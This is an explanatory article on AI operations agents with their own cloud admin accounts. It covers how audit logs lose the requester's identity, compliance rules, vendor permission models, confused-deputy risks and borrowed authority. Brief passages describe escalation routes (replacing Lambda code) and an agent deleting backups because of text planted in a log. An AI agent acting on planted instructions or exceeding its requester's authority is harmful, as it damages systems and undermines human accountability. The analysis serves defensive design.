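# AI cloud-operations agents with their own administrative accounts: how the link to the human request is lost, and what a hijacked session can do

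## Cloud accounts, audit logs and the rule that actions trace to a person

An operations agent is an AI system that investigates, configures or repairs cloud infrastructure by calling the cloud provider's interfaces. An engineer can start it by typing a request such as "checkout is slow, find out why and fix it" into a chat window, or a monitoring alarm can start it automatically. The agent reads metrics and logs, decides what to do, and makes changes such as restarting a server, editing a firewall rule or enlarging a database. To do this, it needs an account with the provider, and that account often belongs to the agent rather than the engineer.

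Giving an AI agent its own administrative account can create two separate problems. The account may permit far more than the work requires, and the provider's log may identify only that account, so later readers can't tell who requested a change or what they asked for. Fixing one problem doesn't fix the other. An agent with tightly limited permissions can still leave anonymous entries, and recording an engineer's name with every action doesn't prevent the agent from deleting the production database. Attribution means establishing which person, agent and instruction lay behind a logged action. Much of the difficulty comes from ordinary features of cloud accounts that are older than any AI product.

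### From a request to a log entry

A company that rents computing from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud controls it by sending requests to the provider's programming interface. The web console, command-line tools, deployment scripts and agents all send these requests. Each request names an operation and its parameters (for example, move this database to that size of machine) and includes proof of who is calling.

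The provider first authenticates the caller. On AWS, a credential has a public half, the access key ID, and a secret half. The caller's software uses the secret to compute a signature over the request. AWS repeats the computation, and a match shows that the sender holds the secret. Azure and Google Cloud rely mostly on tokens. The caller proves its identity once to an identity service, receives a token valid for about an hour, and attaches it to each request. Both methods tell the provider which credential was used, but not who used it or whether the caller was a person or a program.

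The next step is authorisation, in which the provider collects the policies that apply to the account and checks whether they permit this operation on this resource. AWS denies an operation unless a policy allows it, and an explicit denial in any policy overrides every permission. The check applies to the calling account, so if a junior engineer is not allowed to delete databases but the agent's account is, a deletion the engineer gets the agent to request will pass unless something outside this check stops it.

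The provider then writes an entry in its audit log, which is called CloudTrail on AWS, the Activity Log on Azure and Cloud Audit Logs on Google Cloud. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* documents the part of an entry that describes the caller. In one sample, the caller is a user with a personal account, and the entry gives her name, Alice. In another, the caller is using a role, an account-like AWS identity that different callers can take on temporarily. That entry gives the role's name and a session name but doesn't name a person. CloudTrail has fields that can keep the original person's identifier when a role is used, but they appear only in certain configurations.

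Cloud providers separate managing a resource from reading or writing the data in it. Creating a storage bucket or resizing a database server is management, while fetching a file from the bucket or changing a customer's row in the database is data access. An account can have permission for one without the other, but the separation is incomplete, because the AWS operation that resizes a database server can also reset its administrator password. Logging is divided the same way. CloudTrail records management operations by default but data operations only after the customer turns that on, and Google Cloud also leaves most data-access logging off by default. An SQL statement that a program sends directly to a database server bypasses the provider's interface, so it reaches none of these logs unless the database is set up to keep and export its own.

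### Accounts that belong to software

A service account belongs to software rather than to a person. The term covers AWS roles when software uses them, and Azure's managed identities, whose secrets Azure manages so that developers don't have to store passwords in code. Microsoft recommends managed identities for services that run on Azure and support them, and ordinary application accounts ("service principals") otherwise.

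An AWS role has no standing password. A caller with permission to "assume" the role gets temporary credentials from AWS and loses access when they expire. The period in between is a role session. The credentials are temporary mainly to limit what a thief can do with a stolen one. The session name matters for attribution because the caller's software supplies it when assuming the role, and it can be an engineer's login, a ticket number or a meaningless string.

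Software can act on its own authority or on a person's. In delegated access, as Microsoft describes it, the application acts for a signed-in user, and the receiving system can enforce that user's permissions. In app-only access, the application acts as itself, with no signed-in user. An agent with its own administrative account uses app-only access, even while a signed-in engineer is talking to it.

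The PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the payment-card industry's security rules, counts an account as administrative if it can create or edit other accounts that do administrative work or that reach several systems. An agent that can edit roles would meet that test, but one that can only restart servers might not meet this part of the definition, even though it could still take a shop offline.

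Accounts of this kind are common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) repeats an industry count of 144 non-human identities for every human one in large organisations. It also reports that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys, while 21.9% treat an agent as an identity in its own right. These figures are second-hand, so they are better evidence that such accounts are common than of any exact share.

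### The same change made by an engineer, a script and an agent

Suppose an online shop's database is short of memory and needs a larger machine. The cloud provider receives the same resize call however the change is made, but the records surrounding the call differ. In the table, a commit is a change saved to a code repository under its author's name. The agent journal is the agent product's own record of conversations, reasoning steps and tool calls, kept separately from the cloud audit log.

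| Route | What happens | Account in the cloud audit log | Where the person's name is | What explains the choice of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer at the console | The engineer signs in, opens the database's settings and picks a larger machine | The engineer's own account, or a role session that carries their login | In the log entry | Nothing, unless the engineer wrote a ticket |
| Deployment script | The engineer changes the size in a configuration file, a colleague reviews the commit, and an automated pipeline applies it | The pipeline's service account | In the commit and the review | The commit |
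| Operations agent | The engineer writes that checkout is slow; the agent reads metrics, concludes that the database is short of memory and resizes it | The agent's service account | In the agent journal, if the product keeps one | The agent journal, if the product keeps one |

Deployment pipelines have acted through service accounts for years, so the log entries for their actions don't name a person. This has mostly caused no trouble, because an investigator can usually trace the log entry to the pipeline run, the run to the commit, and the commit to its author. Such tracing works only when teams manage their automation and keys carefully. It fails for a scheduled job that somebody set up two years ago, or a script that an engineer runs from a laptop with a key the whole team uses.

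Besides naming a person, a commit specifies the action. The file gives a machine size, the pipeline requests that size, and anyone can check the file. A request like "Checkout is slow" does not specify an action. The agent could have resized the database, restarted it, added a cache or concluded that the network was to blame, and it chose while it ran, based partly on whatever it happened to read. Repeating the request may not reproduce the choice. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. To explain the resize, an investigator needs the requester (the person whose instruction led the agent to act), the approver if someone permitted the step, the wording of the request, and the material the agent read before it decided.

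The agent is not the worst of the three routes in every respect. An engineer at the console leaves a name but no reason, while a good agent journal preserves more about why a change happened than most tickets do. An agent that only proposes a commit, which a person reviews and a pipeline applies, belongs in the script's row of the table and has the script's advantages. When the agent makes the call directly, the link to the request can be lost, because the name and the reason are in one product's private record, the action is in the provider's log, and the two may share no identifier.

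If sixty engineers are allowed to talk to the agent, an action logged under its account could have come from any of them, or from any alarm that can start the agent.

### Why security rules ask for a person

Rules about individual accounts are decades older than cloud agents. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, now at version 4.0.1, binds organisations that handle card data. Requirement 8.2.1 gives every user a unique ID, with the stated objective that all actions by all users be attributable to an individual. According to the explanatory text, if several people share a password, any of them could have taken a given action, and the organisation can hold none of them to account. The Council's FAQ *Does PCI DSS Requirement 8.2.2 allow users to share authentication credentials?* adds that attribution speeds containment. If an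 attacker uses Alice's login to give an agent orders, a responder who can trace the orders to that login can disable it. Without that link, the responder can switch off the agent for everybody, but the compromised login stays open.

Two requirements deal with the awkward cases. Requirement 8.2.2 covers shared credentials and allows them only as an exception, under six conditions:

- the organisation prevents use unless an exceptional circumstance calls for it;
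- use lasts only as long as that circumstance;
- someone documents the business justification;
- management explicitly approves;
- the organisation confirms the individual's identity before giving access;
- every action is attributable to an individual user.

Requirement 8.6.1 applies nearly the same six conditions to system or application accounts that a person can log into. It was a recommendation until 31 March 2025 and has been mandatory since.

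A separate requirement, 10.2.2, says each log entry must record a user identification, the type of event, the date and time, success or failure, the origin, and the affected data or resource. The entry need not include the instruction that led to the action. The "user" need not be human either, since the standard's introduction to Requirement 8 refers to tracing actions to known and authorised "users and processes". AWS's *PCI DSS Security Maturity Model* lists CloudTrail events attributable to unique identities as evidence for Requirement 8.2. An agent's role is a unique identity, so, taken literally, this evidence could be complete without naming any person.

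NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, comes closer to the agent's situation. FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services for government use, reprints the current text in its *Identification and Authentication (IA)*. Control IA-2 requires organisations to identify their users uniquely and to "associate that unique identification with processes acting on behalf of those users". An operations agent carrying out an engineer's request looks very much like such a process. The official discussion of IA-2, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 IA-2 Mappings*, is milder: because processes run for groups and roles, organisations "may require" the identification of individuals within group accounts.

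The enhancement IA-2(5) requires each user to authenticate individually before getting access to a shared account or resource. A chat product with a personal login would seem to satisfy it, even if the engineer's name goes no further than the chat. A separate control, AU-3, covers the content of audit records and requires them to include the identity of individuals, subjects or objects associated with an event. The engineer who requested the resize is surely associated with it, but so is the agent's account, and AU-3 gives neither priority.

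AU-10, on non-repudiation, is the strictest of the relevant controls. In it, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* calls for "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting on an individual's behalf, performed an action. The organisation chooses which actions the control covers. NIST's examples include approving a procurement request, so the control can apply to the person who approves an agent's plan as well as the person who requested it. NIST mentions digital signatures as one technique, and a name that an agent types into a free-text field would be much weaker evidence.

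The HIPAA Security Rule, which governs electronic health records in the United States, is the least detailed of these rules. It requires organisations to assign a unique name or number for identifying and tracking user identity (45 CFR 164.312(a)(2)(i)), and it defines a user as a person or entity with authorised access. It has no equivalent of the PCI conditions on shared or system accounts, so an organisation that runs an agent would have to work out what the general duty requires.

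### Whether chatting with an agent counts as using its account

The PCI conditions on system accounts depend on the word "interactive", which is hard to apply to operations agents. The standard defines interactive login as "the ability for a person to log into a system or application account" as they would into an ordinary user account. An engineer using an agent through a chat window logs into the chat product as themselves, and the agent's software obtains the role's credentials without showing them to the engineer. If nobody can log into the role directly, Requirement 8.6.1 does not apply to it. Starting a deployment pipeline is not interactive login under this definition either, and a chat request to an agent could be treated the same way.

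The standard's reason for the rule weakens that reading. According to the standard, when people log into system accounts there is "no accountability and traceability of actions taken by the user", and the agent's log entries have much the same problem. Some of the wording is also broader than login. The stated objective of 8.6.1 concerns accounts "when used interactively", and Requirement 10.2.1.2 requires logs of any interactive "use" of system accounts. The comparison with the pipeline button also holds only for some chats. The button starts steps that people fixed beforehand, but an engineer who tells the agent to run a particular command and reads the output in the reply has something close to a terminal on the agent's account.

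If chat counts as interactive use, the organisation must prevent it except in exceptional circumstances, and then only allow it with management's approval. That would rule out an operations agent as an everyday tool wherever card data is in scope. If chat does not count, the agent's account may also be exempt from multi-factor login under Requirement 8.4.2, which excludes system accounts "performing automated functions". The engineer would then need a second factor only to log in to the chat product, and only if that product requires one.

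Under PCI DSS, an organisation can avoid this dilemma by taking a "customized approach", which means showing that it meets a requirement's objective by other means. The objective of 8.6.1 is that interactive actions be authorised and attributable to an individual person, and it omits the requirement's condition about exceptional circumstances. An agent could plausibly meet that objective if it tied each call to its requester, but not if it logged only its own role and an assessor considered the chat interactive.

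As of October 2026, no authority appears to have settled the question. The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* calls for a single human to be answerable for what an AI system does, but that could as easily be the system's owner as the person who typed the request. Alejandro Revilla, founder of the payments-software project jPOS, argues in *PCI DSS and the AI Agent Era* that PCI DSS recognizes only human users and service accounts, and that an agent is neither. This slightly overstates the gap, because the agent's account fits among "application and system accounts", with all the duties that follow. The unsettled part is how the standard treats the conversation between the user and the agent. NIST's IA-2 avoids this problem because a process can act on behalf of a user whether or not the exchange counts as interactive. However, it doesn't define how far the association with the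 user must extend, or specifically address an agent triggered by an alarm.

The payment card rules may change. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026) opened version 4.0.1 to comment from 3 June to 20 July, and the accompanying announcement, *Request for Comments*, invited suggestions on AI for the next version. Until that version appears, an organisation with an agent in its card environment has to choose an interpretation of the current rules and justify it to its assessor, which is much easier if it can name the person who made the request.

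## How an operations agent gets its credential and what the credential permits

What an operations agent can do depends on its account's permissions, whether or not the log names the requester. Somebody chose those permissions during set-up, often by picking an option on an installation page. The operations agents sold by Microsoft and AWS get their authority in different ways.

### Azure SRE Agent tries its own identity first

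Microsoft's product is Azure SRE Agent, named after site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. According to Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*, creating an agent also creates a managed identity, which the agent uses to sign in to Azure. What the identity can do depends on its roles. An Azure role is a bundle of permissions (an AWS role is itself an identity). An administrator assigns the role to an identity over a set of resources, which can be a resource group, a folder of related servers and databases, or a subscription, which holds many resource groups.

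The person creating the agent picks the resource groups it will manage and one of two permission levels. At the Reader level, the agent's identity gets roles for viewing resources, querying logs and reading metrics. The Privileged level adds contributor roles, which allow changes. Azure selects the contributor roles based on what the resource groups contain, so a group containing container apps adds the Container App Contributor role.

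The Reader level includes some write access. At both levels, the identity gets the Monitoring Contributor role over the whole subscription so that the agent can acknowledge and close alerts, and the role also lets it update monitoring settings. A Reader-level agent that can't restart a server could still close the alert about the server being down, even outside the resource groups it looks after. Microsoft says that an agent created without any resource groups has no permissions, which seems to conflict with listing a subscription-wide role as "always assigned", so a cautious customer would check the actual role assignments.

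The level sets only the identity's initial permissions. An administrator can later use one command to give it the Contributor role over an entire resource group. To reduce the identity's access, customers can remove whole resource groups but not individual permissions, according to Microsoft.

A separate setting, the run mode, determines whether the agent asks before acting, but doesn't add any permissions. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change and waits for approval. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change without waiting. Microsoft's customers set the mode for each response plan (the instructions for handling one kind of incident) and each scheduled task, so the same agent can need approval to change the database but restart web servers without it.

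When the agent needs to do something, the check runs in this order:

1. The agent tries the operation with its managed identity.
2. If the identity has the necessary role, Azure carries out the operation. In Review mode, somebody first has to click "Approve action".
3. If the identity lacks the role, the agent asks for a person's permissions. An Administrator can click "Grant permissions", and the agent runs the command again with that Administrator's credentials.

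The third step, on-behalf-of access, is a form of delegated access. Microsoft applies the same order to chats, incidents, scheduled runs and autonomous operations. An agent in Autonomous mode with only Reader permissions therefore has to ask for an Administrator's authorisation before it can repair anything.

"Administrator" here is a role in the agent product. Readers can view the agent's conversations, Standard Users can also chat and request actions, and Administrators can approve those actions. In Microsoft's example, an engineer who is a Standard User types "Fix the config issue", the agent drafts a plan, a manager who is an Administrator approves it, and the agent carries it out with its managed identity. The documented steps don't include checking whether the engineer or the manager had permission to make the change themselves. Azure checks a person's own permissions only after finding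 that the agent's are insufficient.

As a result, the permissions of the people around the agent matter less as the company gives the agent more power. A Reader-level agent restarts a server using the rights of an Administrator who agreed to lend them, while a Privileged agent restarts it without relying on anyone else's rights.

An Administrator may also lend the agent more access than a single command needs. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* says that the agent returns to its own identity once the operation completes. The version on the product's own site adds that Microsoft stores the Administrator's token with the approval record, and that in a deep investigation the agent reuses it for every operation in that task, though not in other tasks. An Administrator who approves one restart during a deep investigation may therefore be lending the agent all the access the token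 allows until the investigation ends.

### AWS DevOps Agent has a second role for changes

AWS DevOps Agent does much the same job. AWS's *Document history* was calling it AWS Ops Agent by December 2026. A customer creates an "Agent Space", a container that defines which AWS accounts and outside tools the agent can reach. Each connected account has a role that the DevOps Agent service assumes to make its calls. Since November 2026, a customer can also connect all or part of an AWS Organization (a group of centrally managed accounts) to one Agent Space.

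The ordinary role is for investigation. *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026* (2026), by the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod, reports that versions 8 and 9 of the role's managed policy added only read-only access to further services. Customers can add permissions, but only up to a limit that AWS enforces in the product. On 5 August, AWS extended that limit to everything in its general ReadOnlyAccess policy, plus decrypting data and starting and stopping queries in Athena (a service for searching stored files). Giving the ordinary role permission to delete databases would have no effect, because that permission is outside the limit.

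As late as June 2026, according to AWS, the agent's tools could not change resources, apart from opening tickets and support cases. That restriction ended on 25 August, according to AWS's *What's new*, when the company introduced "directed actions", operations that someone explicitly asks the agent to perform. Directed actions that create or modify resources are off by default. To use them, a customer must turn them on for the Agent Space and register a second, "elevated" role in each account where the agent may make changes.

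Registering either role requires the `iam:PassRole` permission, according to AWS's API reference. This permission lets a person assign a role to an AWS service, and requiring it prevents employees from giving the agent a role they aren't allowed to pass on. AWS checks the installer for this permission at set-up. This check doesn't cover whether the people who later chat with the agent could have used the role themselves.

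### What AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy allows

A customer can let the console create the elevated role. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, did this within days of the launch and found a ready-made policy attached, AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026). Version 2 of the policy, which AWS edited on 19 August, has only two statements, and both grant permissions.

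The first statement uses an element called `NotAction`. An ordinary policy lists the operations it permits, but this one lists the operations it leaves out and permits every other operation AWS offers. Its resource is `*`, meaning every resource in the account, and it has no conditions. It leaves out nine services:

| Prefix in the policy | What the service controls |
|---|---|
| `account` | The account's contact details and the regions it uses |
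| `iam` | Users, roles and the policies attached to them |
| `sts` | Issuing temporary credentials |
| `rolesanywhere` | Credentials for machines outside AWS |
| `cognito-identity` | Temporary AWS credentials for an app's users |
| `identitystore` | The directory of employees and groups |
| `sso` | Which employees can sign in to which accounts |
| `organizations` | Groups of accounts and the central rules over them |
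| `ram` | Sharing resources with other accounts |

The second statement restores access to eight read-only operations from those services. Four read details of the account: its general information, its link to AWS's government regions, its main email address and its list of regions. One lists the account's roles. Two describe the organisation and the central policy in force, and the last decodes the explanation that AWS attaches to some refusals, which can help an agent work out why a call failed.

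The policy allows everything else, including deleting a database, reading the files in a storage bucket, fetching passwords from AWS's secret store and stopping CloudTrail. Because it works by exclusion, it will also allow the use of new services that AWS launches, without anybody editing it. AWS has long offered developers a policy built the same way, PowerUserAccess, which has fewer exclusions. Takayama fairly calls the new policy "a rather broad grant of permissions".

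The exclusions are also weaker than they look. The policy leaves `iam` out of a permission but doesn't deny it, so a second policy on the same role could add it back. The policy also leaves indirect routes to more authority. For example, a company may already have a Lambda function (code that AWS runs on demand) with a powerful role of its own. Replacing the function's code is a Lambda operation, so this policy allows it, and the new code would run with the function's role. Someone could also share a bucket's files with an outside account by editing the bucket's own policy, without using `ram`.

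However, AWS describes the elevated role as a ceiling, and no session receives all of its permissions. For each change that somebody approves, AWS issues credentials with a session policy, a temporary limit that narrows them to that operation. The session policy can include only actions from a list that AWS supports. In one test, Takayama deleted the firewall rule that let a test application reach its database. The agent diagnosed the fault but couldn't restore the rule, because the operation wasn't on the list, even though the role's policy allowed it. In a second test, of a broken network connection, the agent added the missing route and the application recovered.

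The agent also refuses some operations regardless of the policy or any approval, according to the AWS documentation that Takayama quotes. It won't hand a role to a service, change permissions boundaries (limits on how much power a role can have), or delete resources such as servers, buckets and databases. The refusal to hand over roles would stop it from creating a new Lambda function with a powerful role. Replacing an existing function's code doesn't involve handing over a role, so whether the agent could do that would depend on the supported list.

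So the policy permits more than the agent can currently do. But AWS maintains the supported list, and if it adds an action that the broad policy already covers, the agent could use that action without the customer changing the role. Customers can set a limit that AWS can't change by replacing the managed policy with a narrower one. AWS itself advises restricting the role to the actions the agent should take.

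### Google Cloud and agents that companies build themselves

Google Cloud's closest product is Gemini Cloud Assist, a console assistant that helps engineers investigate faults. It appears to work mainly with the permissions of whoever is signed in, so it probably has less authority of its own for others to use, though this may not be true of every newer feature. A company that wants an agent with a separate account on Google Cloud can build one and attach a service account to the machine that runs it. Software on the machine requests a token from a local address, and Google supplies a short-lived one for that service account.

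The most basic self-built agent uses a static key. An engineer creates an AWS user called something like `ops-agent`, attaches a broad policy, generates an access key and pastes it into the agent's configuration file. The agent signs every call with that key, whether the request came from a director, an intern or an alarm, and whether the call reads a metric or drops a table of backups. The key doesn't expire, so anyone who copies the file can use it from another computer until somebody notices and revokes it, unless the policy restricts where calls may come from. No list of supported actions or session policy narrows the agent's access, so all the account's permissions are available on every call.

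Teams can improve on a single static key without buying a product. Classmethod's *Safe AWS operations with AI* sets up two agents in Kiro CLI, a command-line AI assistant, one with a read-only role and one with an elevated role. The user types a command to switch between them. The language model can't switch, because the program treats the command as ordinary text if it appears in the model's reply. The user therefore decides when the model can make changes, whereas with one static key the model's choice of command determines whether the next call reads or changes something. The conversation carries over between roles, so anything the model read while restricted is still there when it gains the power to make changes.

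### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

Using a program to access something its user isn't allowed to touch is an old problem. Norm Hardy named it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler kept statistics about its own use, so the operating system let it write to files in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records.

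A customer running the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the compiler to open it, and the debugging output overwrote the bills.

Every permission check in this story gave the correct result. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. Tymshare authorized it to write statistics, the customer authorized it to write output, and it could not specify to the operating system which authority applied to a given write. A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a reference to a file that carries the permission to use it. The customer would pass the compiler a capability for a file they could already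 write to, and the compiler would use its own capability only for the statistics.

An operations agent with an administrative account is in the compiler's position, but Hardy's remedy is harder to apply to it. The Tymshare customer named a file, but an engineer who reports that checkout is slow can't grant access to the right database before anyone knows that the database is at fault. The engineer could grant it once the agent has a diagnosis, which is roughly what happens when an Azure Administrator clicks "Grant permissions".

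AWS's documentation also discusses preventing confused deputies, but in a narrower sense. The DevOps Agent service works for many customers, so one customer might register another customer's role and have the service use it. AWS prevents this with conditions in the role that restrict its use to a particular account and to Agent Spaces within that account. AWS included such conditions when it changed the roles in secondary accounts on 8 July 2026 to trust the service directly. The conditions keep other companies out, but they don't distinguish between two colleagues with different permissions who use the same Agent Space, because both colleagues' requests come from an allowed account and Agent Space.

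### How much authority a requester can borrow

Let U be the set of operations, each on a particular resource, that the requester's own account permits, and let A be the corresponding set for the agent's account. The requester can already do everything in U without the agent. The authority that a requester can borrow from the agent is therefore A − U ("A minus U"), the operations in A that are not in U.

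Suppose Ben, a junior engineer at an online shop, can use an agent whose account has four permissions.

| Operation | Ben (U) | Agent (A) | Both | A − U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read checkout metrics | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Restart the checkout server | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Modify the orders database server | no | yes | no | yes |
| Delete files from the backup bucket | no | yes | no | yes |
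| Publish pages on the marketing site | yes | no | no | no |

Ben has three permissions and the agent has four, two of which they share. Ben can therefore borrow the agent's other two permissions, which are to modify the orders database server and to delete backups. A − U depends on who is asking. It is empty for a senior engineer whose account already permits all five operations, so the agent saves her some typing but gives her no additional permissions.

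Counting permissions can understate what Ben gains. The agent has the right to modify the database server, so it could reset the administrator password and tell Ben the new one. He might then be able to log in to the database and read every order, although the table doesn't list that access.

A − U can also overstate what Ben can borrow, because the agent may refuse, an approver may say no, and on AWS the operation has to be on the supported list. If S is the set of operations the product will carry out, Ben can borrow at most (A ∩ S) − U. For a self-built agent with a static key and no such list, the upper bound is all of A − U.

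Among sixty engineers with access to the same agent, the gap is widest for those with the fewest permissions of their own. AWS's *DevOps Agent IAM permissions* treats permission to use the agent as separate from the permissions that the agent uses on resources. Its example policy for operators lets them send chat messages and approve mitigation plans, but contains no permission to touch a server or a database. If a person has only that policy, U is empty for those resources, and A − U equals A. AWS added a section to its documentation in November 2026 on how chat uses operator permissions, so the separation may no longer be complete. When an alarm starts the agent, there is no requester, so A − U also equals A.

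### Acting with A, with U, or with what both allow

Lending someone authority they don't hold themselves can be reasonable. A Linux administrator can write a rule that lets Ben restart one program with administrator rights, and a deployment pipeline lets developers change servers they can't log in to. A company may reasonably prefer that Ben resize a database through an agent that checks the metrics first, instead of giving him direct access. But the administrator who writes the Linux rule chooses the exact command in advance. With an agent acting on A, the company lends Ben a whole account, and software chooses the command later, based partly on what Ben says. That can be acceptable if A permits little or if something outside the agent checks each use of A, but a policy that permits everything except nine services is too broad to meet the first condition.

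If the agent acts with U instead, Ben can use it only for things he could have done himself, such as getting metrics, restarts and marketing pages. The risk is then greatest with the most powerful users. When an administrator asks the agent a question, the agent holds all of that administrator's permissions, perhaps including the right to edit roles, and could misuse any of them if it misunderstands the request. Azure's fallback is a variant of this in which the agent uses the permissions of the Administrator who grants them. If Ben made the request, he still benefits from someone else's permissions, but that person had the chance to refuse.

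The strictest of these arrangements allows only actions that both the requester and the agent have permission to take. Ben's agent could then read metrics and restart the checkout server. Requesters could not use the agent to exceed their own permissions, and even an administrator could not make it exceed the limits the company set for it.

With this limit, if Ben is alone on call at three in the morning and the orders database runs out of memory, the agent can tell him what is wrong but can't fix it. The company might respond by giving every on-call engineer permission to modify databases. Engineers could then use that permission directly from the console, which could easily be worse than letting them make changes only through the agent. Runs started by alarms have no requester, so U is empty, A and U have nothing in common, and the agent can't even read a metric. Somebody has to decide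 whose permissions those runs should use, or give them a small fixed set of their own.

Limiting the agent to permissions it shares with the user also doesn't prevent mistakes within those permissions. If the senior engineer asks why the backups are slow, the agent may decide that there are too many old ones and delete them. Her account and the agent's both permit the deletion, so the limit doesn't stop it. The same applies if the agent deletes them because of text that an outsider planted in a log.

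AWS's session policies deal with that case better, because they narrow the role to the operation somebody approved. A session approved for resizing the orders database can't delete backups, whoever asked for it. But AWS's description of the session policy mentions only the approved operation and its resources, not the operator's own permissions. In Takayama's test, the same person asked for the change and clicked "Approve". If Ben could do that, each approval would still let him perform an operation that his own permissions don't allow.

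## Where the requester's name drops out of cloud audit logs

Session policies and approval steps limit what an agent does to a cloud account, but they don't determine whose name the provider records. The example below follows one request from the chat window to the log to show how the requester's name is lost. The request and the people in it are invented, but the fields in the log entry are real AWS fields.

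Dana is an engineer at an online shop. Her own AWS permissions let her view the production databases but not change them. The shop's platform team has built an operations agent that engineers use through the company chat. At 14:01 one Monday, Dana writes, "The orders database is short of memory, please move it up a size." Two minutes later the agent replies that the resize has started.

### From Dana's chat login to the CloudTrail entry

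Five things happen between her message and the log entry.

1. Dana signs in to the chat with her company login and a second factor. The chat service attaches her user ID to the message. AWS plays no part in this.
2. The agent's server receives the message and the user ID. It passes the text to a language model, which proposes an operation: `ModifyDBInstance`, the AWS call that changes a database server's settings, with the database's name and a larger machine size.
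3. The agent's server calls `AssumeRole` to get temporary credentials for a role named `OpsAgentRole`. The call includes a session name, which the platform team's code always sets to `ops-agent`. Dana's name drops out at this step. The server has her user ID in memory but doesn't send it to AWS.
4. The server signs the `ModifyDBInstance` call with the temporary credentials. AWS checks whether `OpsAgentRole` may change the database, finds that it may, and starts the resize.
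5. CloudTrail writes an entry describing the call and the credentials behind it.

AWS never receives Dana's name. The platform team could have sent an identifier for her in step 3, using an optional field called source identity, but AWS doesn't require this by default. If the agent used a static key instead of a role, there would be no step 3, and her name would drop out when the server signed the call.

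A shortened version of the entry looks like this:

```json
{
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "principalId": "AROAEXAMPLEOPS:ops-agent",
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::123456789012:assumed-role/OpsAgentRole/ops-agent",
    "accountId": "123456789012",
    "accessKeyId": "ASIAEXAMPLEKEY",
    "sessionContext": {
      "sessionIssuer": {
        "type": "Role",
        "userName": "OpsAgentRole"
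      },
      "attributes": {
        "creationDate": "2026-10-05T14:02:10Z",
        "mfaAuthenticated": "false"
      }
    }
  },
  "eventTime": "2026-10-05T14:02:41Z",
  "eventName": "ModifyDBInstance",
  "sourceIPAddress": "203.0.113.20",
  "requestParameters": {
    "dBInstanceIdentifier": "orders-prod",
    "dBInstanceClass": "db.r6g.2xlarge"
  }
}
```

The identity fields, following AWS's definitions, mean this:

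| Field | Meaning in Dana's case |
|---|---|
| `type` | The caller used temporary credentials from a role; a person and a program look the same here |
| `principalId` | AWS's internal ID for the role, then the session name |
| `arn` | The same role and session name in readable form |
| `accountId` | The AWS account that owns the role, which is the shop's |
| `accessKeyId` | The public half of the temporary credentials, the same for every call signed with them |
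| `sessionIssuer` | The role that the session came from |
| `creationDate` | When AWS issued the credentials |
| `mfaAuthenticated` | Whether the AWS user behind the credentials also used a second factor |

A reader new to CloudTrail could misread two of these fields. The `userName` inside `sessionIssuer` seems meant for a person's name, but for a role session it holds the role's name. `mfaAuthenticated` is false even though Dana used a second factor ten minutes earlier, because she gave it to the chat product, not to AWS. The source address doesn't identify Dana either, since it belongs to the agent's server rather than her laptop.

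Searching CloudTrail for Dana would not find the resize the agent made for her. If she had tried it herself in the console, AWS would have refused, and CloudTrail would normally have recorded the refused call under her own account.

### Tracing the session back, and where that stops

An investigator can trace the resize one step further back, to the `AssumeRole` call from step 3. CloudTrail also records that call, and the access key ID connects it to the resize. According to AWS, these records allow an `AssumeRole` call to be mapped back to the AWS service it came from or to the account of the "originating user". Here the originating user is whoever called `AssumeRole`, which was the agent's server, so the trace ends there and doesn't reach the person who requested the resize.

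CloudTrail's identity block has other fields that don't appear in Dana's entry. If the agent were an AWS product, `invokedBy` could name the AWS service. If it ran as a Lambda function, `inScopeOf` could identify the function, which would help establish which agent made the call. If the shop had bought its agent from an outside supplier that used AWS's temporary delegated access, `invokedByDelegate` would hold the supplier's account number. The `onBehalfOf` field comes closest to what an investigator needs. It contains a user's ID from IAM Identity Center, AWS's directory for staff logins. AWS fills it in only when the call comes from an Identity Center caller, but Dana's agent called as a role.

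The platform team could also match the chat history to CloudTrail by time. This would probably be good enough if Dana's message was the only one that afternoon. But if her colleague Ravi had written at 14:00 that the orders page was timing out, either message could have led the agent to resize the database, and the CloudTrail entry wouldn't show which one did. Programs often reuse temporary credentials until they expire, so the calls prompted by the two messages might even share an access key ID.

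The requester's name can drop out of the logs even when the agent is well built. Teleport describes the same result on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, where CloudTrail records the action under a generic name such as `agentcore-bot` unless the developer passes the user's identity along with the request. Teleport sells access-control software, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but its description agrees with AWS's own field definitions.

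### The same request on Azure

On Azure, the shop's agent would have a managed identity, and Dana's name would drop out at the equivalent step, when the agent's server gets a token for that identity.

An Azure Activity Log entry identifies who made a change in two fields, `caller` and `claims`. In a sample from Microsoft's *Azure Activity Log event schema*, a user named Rob changes a set of firewall rules. The `caller` field holds his email address, and `claims` copies the contents of his sign-in token, including his full name, his network address and his use of multi-factor login. The entry can describe the requester in this much detail only if the token belongs to a person. A managed identity's token contains nothing about Dana, and `caller` then holds an identifier for the managed identity. In the version of the log that customers query, Microsoft defines the caller column as a GUID, a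 long string of letters and digits. An investigator may have to look up which identity the GUID refers to before trying to find out who was behind the action.

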